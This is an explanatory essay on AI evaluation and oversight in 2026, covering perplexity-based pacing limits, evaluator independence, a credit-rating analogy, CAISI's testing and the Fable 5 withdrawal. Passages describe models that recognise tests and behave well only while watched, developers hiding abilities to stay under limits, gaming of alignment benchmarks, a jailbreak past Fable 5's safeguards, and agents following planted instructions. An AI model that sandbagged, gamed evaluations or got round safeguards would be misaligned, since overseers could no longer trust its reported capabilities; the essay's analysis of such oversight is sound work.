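Esposito and Zhang do have data for a different part of their argument, that people who can write very hard questions are scarce. They studied more than 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that hires out experts for AI training and evaluation. On average, these people earned 15 to 25% more per hour there than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after allowing for field, credentials and experience. This is consistent with scarcity, but the data come from one platform that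 sells this kind of work, and not all the tasks were benchmark questions. If the pattern holds more widely, rich companies will find it easier than universities to commission benchmarks like FrontierMath.

### A yardstick for slowing down

In most of these cases a company wanted a high score. Late in 2026, however, the leading companies began to argue about a measure that would limit them. In September, Amodei had called for developers to slow down together but left open how to measure their speed. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a measure and published OpenAI's own figures.

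During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity shows how well it predicts text that it hasn't seen before:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

*N* is the number of tokens in the text, and *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The average of −ln *p* is about 1.04, and the perplexity is about 2.8, which is equivalent to choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. It would be 0.69 for the better model, down from 1.04.

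OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), so outsiders can't repeat the tests. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), from overfeed.news, reports that OpenAI put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce important new mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

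Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross each limit until people have become good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not name a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty.

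Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The main one is that loss misses what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for doing well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, reproduces some of Kaplan's comparisons with Anthropic's index of overall capability:

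| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through, although o3 was more capable by this index. Similarly, Anthropic's own Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objects that a developer can shift its loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Companies usually cheat on benchmarks to look better, but under this limit they would want to look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give a probability of zero to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on text with that letter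 would be infinite. A milder version would also work. If the better model in the four-token example gave one token a probability of 1/1,000 and left the others at 1/2, its perplexity would jump from 2 to about 9.5. An auditor would easily notice the missing Z but might not notice a subtler trick.

Finally, Kaplan argues that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes a related worry that companies could spend the pause finding better ways to train. They would then have a stock of improvements ready when someone lifted or broke the limit.

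These objections are strong against using loss alone, but Pachocki didn't propose that. He had already admitted that loss is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect progress after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues share several of Kaplan's worries but still think a limit on loss would help, because it would slow at least one source of progress and companies could add other limits later. Kaplan would track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research together. That covers more of the danger, but a company that exceeded one limit and met the others would have more room to argue.

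### Who would each yardstick favour?

A limit on loss would first restrain the company that predicts text best and give its competitors time to catch up. If OpenAI is ahead on this measure, the limit would be an odd way to protect its lead. Outsiders can't tell whether it is ahead, because each company calculates loss with its own code and people can compare only the slopes of the curves. The limit would also favor companies that are good at reinforcement learning, and the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 suggests that OpenAI is one of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures as showing that nearly all its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. But Anthropic's Sonnet models also improved while their loss barely changed, so the limit would leave both companies plenty of room to improve.

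The choice of text would also matter, because a model usually predicts text better when the text resembles its training data. If everyone used OpenAI's source code as the test text, OpenAI's models might reach the limit sooner than equally capable rivals. Each company would therefore want a test text as unlike its own training data as possible, whereas on an ordinary benchmark familiar material is an advantage.

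A limit on capability scores would give more influence to whoever builds the index. Anthropic adapted its index from Epoch AI's public one and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the online profile *Epoch AI*. As with OpenAI's source code, outsiders can't check the result. If Anthropic's index became the shared measure, Anthropic would decide which abilities count towards a rival's limit.

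Computing power is easier to define than capability, but a limit on it would also favor some companies over others. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. A limit at that level would not have restricted most of them, including some of the most capable models in the world. It would have been more restrictive for any company that needed more computing power to reach the same ability.

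None of this shows that either company chose its position for commercial advantage. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Within two weeks, Anthropic published its own curve, including three unreleased internal models, although no law required it to. That is some evidence that a proposed measurement can change what a powerful rival does, but sharing a graph is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run.

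Someone would have to check that companies comply with a binding limit. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test text. They expect catching manipulation to be harder, because auditors would have to examine the companies' training methods and data, and perhaps retrain a model to see whether its maker had hidden some of its abilities.

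## Can outside evaluators be independent of the companies they test?

Outside evaluators need the developer's permission to examine a private AI model more closely than the public can. The developer therefore usually chooses the evaluator, sets the terms of access, and has some say over what the evaluator publishes. In one exception, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 without the company's involvement, according to the list of assessments in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. DeepSeek lets people download its models, but most of the leading American companies don't.

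### What METR could see and publish

In early 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let it test internal models, read the models' written reasoning, and review non-public evidence about whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside a company. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one about the industry. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary, says the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls the change a meaningful improvement, but adds that METR didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

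On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and a place to work. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) adds that they can use nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

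Three weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

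METR's right to disclose the cuts at least lets readers know how much they have to take on trust, but they still can't check the conclusions. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second evaluator might have read it differently.

### Money and the next invitation

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic's other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, works for a fee. Accenture's staff will work inside Anthropic, test new models and their safeguards, and watch how the company makes decisions. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work.

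Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither exists yet. It defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no shares in the company and doesn't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can make a fair case that it is financially independent. It earns close to $70 billion a year, so even Anthropic's whole billion would equal only about 1.4% of one year's revenue. Operational independence is harder to show, since Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI and has built Claude into its own work.

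A small nonprofit may depend more on a developer than a large contractor does, even if no money changes hands. Suppose future work with a company is worth $2 million to an evaluator, and a harsh report lowers the chance of another invitation from 90% to 50%. On average, publishing that report costs the evaluator $800,000. An unpaid evaluator would risk losing access to the models it exists to study. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told the news organisation CalMatters that evaluators admit to being careful because "we want them to let us back in" (*'Evaluators' Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, republished by Lost Coast Outpost, 2026).

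Careers create a similar problem. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard for independence called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop a company from using future access to pressure evaluators. Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traced how staff and donors link the Forum's members to the AI industry. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

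These ties give evaluators a motive to be lenient, but they don't show that anyone softened a report, and METR's disclosure of Anthropic's redactions is some evidence against it. Some of the gaps would be easy to narrow. For example, US law makes members of a company's audit team wait a year before taking a senior finance job at that company, and AEF-1 could include a similar rule.

### What access leaves out

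By autumn 2026 several companies had promised outsiders more access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful. An evaluator with a company laptop can read a lot and still have no good way to show that a model is safe.

One difficulty is that outside evaluators often have nothing definite to verify. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against accounting rules. By contrast, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A company can report good scores on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether training has just taught the model to game them. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish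 the evidence itself, so that other researchers can develop better standards.

That conflicts with Anthropic's case for private access, which is that some evidence would help malicious users or competitors. Both concerns are reasonable. Instructions for an attack should probably stay private for a long time. But the concern about competitors justifies less secrecy, because almost anything informative about how a leading company does research could help a competitor.

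Evaluators also need skill and repeatable methods. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, made this point about the METR arrangement, according to EconoTimes. An evaluation is particularly hard to repeat when only one team has seen the evidence.

More access can still solve some problems that better methods alone can't. A model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026), a private evaluator, argues that outsiders therefore need "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks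 for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

Without a definition of "embedded evaluator", companies decide what they have promised. In September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would have embedded evaluators with the access of an employee, as Anthropic had. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under a separate White House accord, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible.

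### Will audits become compulsory?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, SpaceX's AI division, signed that accord in late September 2026. Its four-point plan includes independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. In December the White House added dates, and the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

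California has gone further, though the two laws Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September mainly concern the evaluators. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. Standards and a registry don't by themselves require developers to undergo audits. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend in November whether the state should require the most advanced developers to take in embedded evaluators, and whether it should define an adequate audit.

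The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would have outside experts judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supported the bill in August, partly because it would create a market for this work. But in a market, careless auditors may undercut careful ones, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for rules to prevent this. Its author has a business interest in such rules, but the concern is sound, since a company that has to buy an audit and doesn't care about the findings will look for a cheap one.

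### The lesson of credit ratings

Credit ratings show what can happen when companies choose and pay their own assessors and the law relies on the result. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in the early 1970s agencies began charging bond issuers instead. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) started using ratings from recognised agencies to set how much capital brokers had to hold. Other regulators later wrote ratings into rules for banks and investment funds. A triple-A rating, the top grade, was then valuable to an issuer even if investors didn't believe it, because it made the bond easier or cheaper for regulated institutions to hold.

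Banks that turned home loans into securities could approach several rating agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry into the 2008 crisis, reported in 2011 that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. A US Senate subcommittee found that the agencies had cut to junk more than 90% of the triple-A ratings on securities from 2006 and 2007 that contained subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit.

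Those figures measure how far the agencies revised their ratings, and the losses were much smaller. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig calculated that triple-A mortgage securities issued up to 2008 had lost an average of 2.3% by the end of 2013. Conflicts of interest weren't the only cause of the bad ratings. The Commission also blamed Moody's models, which didn't sufficiently account for a nationwide fall in house prices. A fully independent agency using the same models would have made many of the same mistakes. Similarly, a fully independent AI evaluator can still use a bad test.

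The comparison with credit rating agencies fits AI best where an evaluator needs repeat business from a few powerful customers. A handful of banks supplied much of the agencies' mortgage work, and only about half a dozen American companies build the most advanced models. The comparison fits less well on payment, because METR takes no payment. METR also publishes its reasoning and says what is missing, whereas a bond investor could easily read only the letter grade.

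Another difference is that a company can release an AI model without an outside verdict, so it has less reason to shop for a favourable one. Some proposed reforms could change that. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes a system in which the government sets safety standards and licensed private organisations compete to check whether AI systems meet them. Companies that opt in would gain public trust and "legal clarity". If they can choose their verifier, the system would recreate much of the old rating system, because a favourable verdict would have legal value and the verifiers would compete for the customers they judge. Clear government standards would limit the damage, but no one yet knows how to write them for the most serious risks.

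AI evaluators' mistakes may also be harder to detect. Mortgage borrowers began missing payments within a year or two, which showed that the ratings were wrong. An evaluator who says a catastrophe is unlikely could be mistaken for many years before anyone finds out.

### A clearinghouse between the two sides

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body between developers and auditors. Developers that opt in would pay a fee towards its cost. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, help new firms enter the market, and assign an auditor to each audit. In the example above, a harsh report cost the evaluator $800,000 because it made the next invitation less likely. The evaluator would not face that loss if the clearinghouse assigned auditors without regard to their past verdicts.

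A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that outside evaluators can be made more independent. Factories there had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and three fellow economists (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central pool, and had other people recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the improvement can't all be credited to random assignment. They could also check a reading by measuring the same chimney again, and there is no equally simple way to check an AI evaluator's results.

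The audits in Gujarat were also compulsory, while the Federation's fee is optional, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out or leave after the first harsh report. No single company would pay its own auditor, but the system would still need enough companies to stay in it. A compulsory fee would fix this, but Congress would have to stand up to the AI industry, and it declined to stand up to the rating agencies after the financial crisis. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to issuers, but the final law asked the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never set up the system.

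Accreditation could also protect the firms that already dominate the field. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a similar fund under an independent nonprofit and suggests requiring assessors to have a track record in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The requirement is sensible, but a new firm can't build a record on private models until a company gives it access. Credit ratings are a discouraging precedent. In the early 2000s, the SEC recognized only three agencies. Congress made entry easier in 2006 and others joined, yet the same three still issue more than 90% of ratings. The Federation's money for new entrants would help, as would letting them work alongside an established auditor first.

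The shortage of experts is a more serious objection. According to the Fortune article, most experts in the safety of the most advanced models work at the companies that build them. A strict rule against hiring these companies' former staff would exclude many of the people best able to do the job, while a loose one would leave the conflicts of interest that Bak-Coleman describes. The shortage also makes it harder for the clearinghouse to assign evaluators neutrally. If only two firms can assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and one has a conflict of interest, the clearinghouse has to choose the other.

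A federal clearinghouse could free auditors from the companies but leave them exposed to an administration that wants a particular result. The Federation itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of politics, and the White House's quick removal of CAISI's head also suggests this. A nonprofit clearinghouse would reduce that risk but would have less power to make companies give auditors access. Either could start by assigning and paying auditors, which requires less agreement about how to measure risk than accrediting them does.

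## What can governments do once their tests count?

An institute can find that a model is dangerous, but somebody else has to act on it. If the institute in the invented case rates Model X "high risk", the ministry could ask the developer to delay the release, impose export controls to keep foreigners from using the model, refuse to buy it, or fine the developer for testing it badly. A request for delay works only if the developer cooperates. Export controls and fines need a law that authorizes them. The ministry needs hardly any legal power to refuse to buy the model, since a customer can turn down any product.

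### From safety institute to "super intelligence"

The US AI Safety Institute began work within NIST in 2024 and tested new models before release with its British counterpart. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the US institute would become CAISI. NIST (2025) described the new body as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI.

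CAISI's name changed again after President Trump ordered a switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", as Leong (2026) reported in September in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*. It is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, although most of its published assessments carry the earlier name. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

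The institute makes voluntary agreements with developers, tests for dangerous abilities, and assesses adversaries' systems for backdoors and "malign foreign influence", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It therefore has to look for political influence in Chinese models but not in American ones.

### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary programme to test "covered frontier models", roughly the most capable general-purpose systems. Developers would let government officials examine these models before releasing them to the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes this as voluntary national security oversight that stops short of licensing.

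The length of the early access period had been disputed. According to Lawfare, the White House called off an earlier signing hours beforehand, after phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Twelve days later, Trump signed a version that cut the period from 90 days to 30. Both versions included a disclaimer that nothing in the scheme authorised compulsory licensing, because some critics feared that a voluntary review would become compulsory.

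*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argued two days later that the same section built much of the structure a compulsory system would need. The disclaimer was tested soon afterward.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to S&P Global, it required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to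 check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day.

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and builds rival models, so it could benefit commercially from either Anthropic's success or its setbacks.

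The public record does not show what part test results played in the government's decision. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. According to Anthropic, no tester had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. The public record also does not show whether officials considered those results, whether CAISI checked Amazon's finding before 12 June, or what result would have kept the models available.

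Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it wasn't based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. That's fair on the public evidence, though officials may have had private evidence that would make the decision look better. Congress learned little more at a House hearing, where the Commerce undersecretary, Jeffrey Kessler, would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report about Amazon's chief executive.

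Tests had a more visible role in the models' return. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and that it blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought so of the old safeguards too, its results were an argument against the ban. But the only public account of CAISI's opinion comes from Anthropic, which benefits from it. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CyberScoop. A few days earlier, Fortune (2026) had found it unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the officials.

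The two sides may have been measuring different things. The government was apparently worried that someone had got past the safeguards, which Anthropic doesn't deny. Anthropic asked whether getting past them gave an attacker anything new. It tried the same exploit task on a range of other models, and all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. A group of leading cybersecurity experts also argued that weaker models had the same problem, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

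If Anthropic is right, the repair achieved very little. Fable now passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which could identify the same flaws in Anthropic's own tests. The new classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The government could reply that it had good reason not to wait. A gap in Fable's safeguards had come to light within days of the launch, and the model behind them was better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws.

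Anthropic blames the dispute partly on the lack of an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is, and is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria: how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion.

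Under that first criterion, the same jailbreak gets a lower score as other models improve, because "existing tools" then include more dangerous abilities. Every new jailbreak could look minor while attackers as a whole became much more capable. The companies drafting the scale would also be among those subject to it, so a government that adopted it would give them some say over when the government could act.

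### Does a developer now need permission?

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the go-ahead for a broad launch.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Adam Conner, who wrote the article, returned to the subject in Lawfare in October. People on the right have made the same argument. In June, on the day OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the programme an involuntary system of preapproval.

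The description is accurate for June and July. OpenAI had just seen its competitor Anthropic lose its two best models overnight, so it had good reason to treat a request as mandatory. It is harder to say whether a permanent system exists, because the government could also have been improvising in two cases a month apart or less. OpenAI had also said it would comply with the order soon after it was signed, before the government used export controls against Anthropic.

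Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects mainly to the lack of public rules, and wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

The administration finished its written testing framework by the 1 August deadline, but Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it wouldn't disclose the contents, who had read them or when companies would start using them. The public therefore doesn't know which metrics the framework uses or what result would delay a release. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would hurt UK AISI, which relies on American companies for access to their private models.

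The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to many government records. It then sued to enforce the request, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In September the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages contained very little information.

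That month Protect Democracy narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government about the records. The government still declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the official list of withheld records, which total 60 pages and include a seven-page framework dated 31 July. Officials cited three exemptions for the framework, covering classified information, material that other laws make secret, and internal deliberations.

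Some secrecy makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, and a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. But the government could still publish which abilities it tests, what result leads to a delay and how a developer can appeal, just as an exam board can publish the syllabus and pass mark without giving away the questions. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether a model is late because it failed a test or because officials prefer a competitor. Conner imagines a government that secretly gives one party's national committee, but not the other's, early access to a new model before an election. He has no evidence that this has happened, but the public would have no way of knowing if it did.

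### How CAISI rates Chinese models

CAISI has published far more about Chinese models than about the American models that the government held back. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. One American model also cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

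The differences in security were larger. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on it were also 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they encountered.

CAISI also reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told CAISI to examine Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship".

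Chinese regulations require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so there is a good case for measuring how this affects their answers. A newspaper or school that builds on a Chinese model would want to know. But a test made up only of one government's narratives can't show which model is least political. An American model could repeat the US government's talking points and still get a perfect score on a test of Chinese ones. A fairer test would include misleading claims by several governments, including the American one, and have people from different countries grade the answers.

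Critics also objected to the security findings. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, argued in October 2025 that CAISI had presented the ordinary weaknesses of a lightly protected model as a threat, without finding a backdoor or spyware. He had a point about the presentation, because a model that follows malicious instructions isn't the same as one secretly designed to serve the Chinese government. Still, those weaknesses can harm a company if they lead its AI agent to leak customers' data.

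By the following spring CAISI's methods were easier to check. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covers nine benchmarks in five subjects and concludes that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones. These are the percentages of tasks that three of the models solved:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
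| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (software) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 |

CAISI combined the results with a method from school testing that estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. The probability *p* that model *i* solves task *j* is

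$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

where *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. CAISI then converted ability into a points scale on which every extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points, Opus 4.6 got 999 and V4 got 800. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

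The choice of subjects affects the ranking. CAISI weights the five subjects equally, and a simple average of the percentages on that basis puts Opus 4.6 ahead of V4, 70.7 to 63.1. On science and mathematics alone, V4 leads 89.2 to 87.6. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks put V4 about two months behind the leaders instead of eight, so much of the apparent gap between the two countries depends on who picks the tests.

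CAISI's choice is probably the better guide. All three models scored above 90% in mathematics, which leaves little room to tell them apart. V4 did much worse on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks CAISI describes as held out, so developers had less chance to train on them. CAISI also fixed its set of benchmarks before it saw any results, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set the model up properly. But CAISI built PortBench itself and keeps the tasks private, so outsiders, including DeepSeek, can't repeat that test and have to take the result on trust.

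The report also includes findings that favour DeepSeek, which counts against the idea that CAISI just writes what the administration wants. On five of seven benchmarks, V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI judged most comparable. In 2025, the cost comparison had favoured an American model. CAISI has since assessed two models from another Chinese company, Z.ai, GLM-5.2 (released in June) and GLM-5.3 (released in August).

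### Buying without a ban

These evaluations could affect what the American government buys. NIST lists an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. The agreement is meant to support testing when the government chooses models for USAi, its shared AI platform. A developer that does badly could lose a large customer even if no one bans its product. Other buyers might follow the government's choices, since few can afford to run such tests themselves.

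So far, the best-known government decisions about AI suppliers have not depended on these tests. Reuters reported in March 2025 that parts of the Commerce Department had banned DeepSeek from government devices. CAISI, which belongs to the same department, published its first DeepSeek results six months later. The Defense Department has also tried to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", in a dispute that began over contract terms.

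### Europe's duty to test

In the European Union, a developer can break the law by testing its model badly, even if the model is harmless. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The duty took effect in August 2025. The Act doesn't set a minimum score for putting a model on the market.

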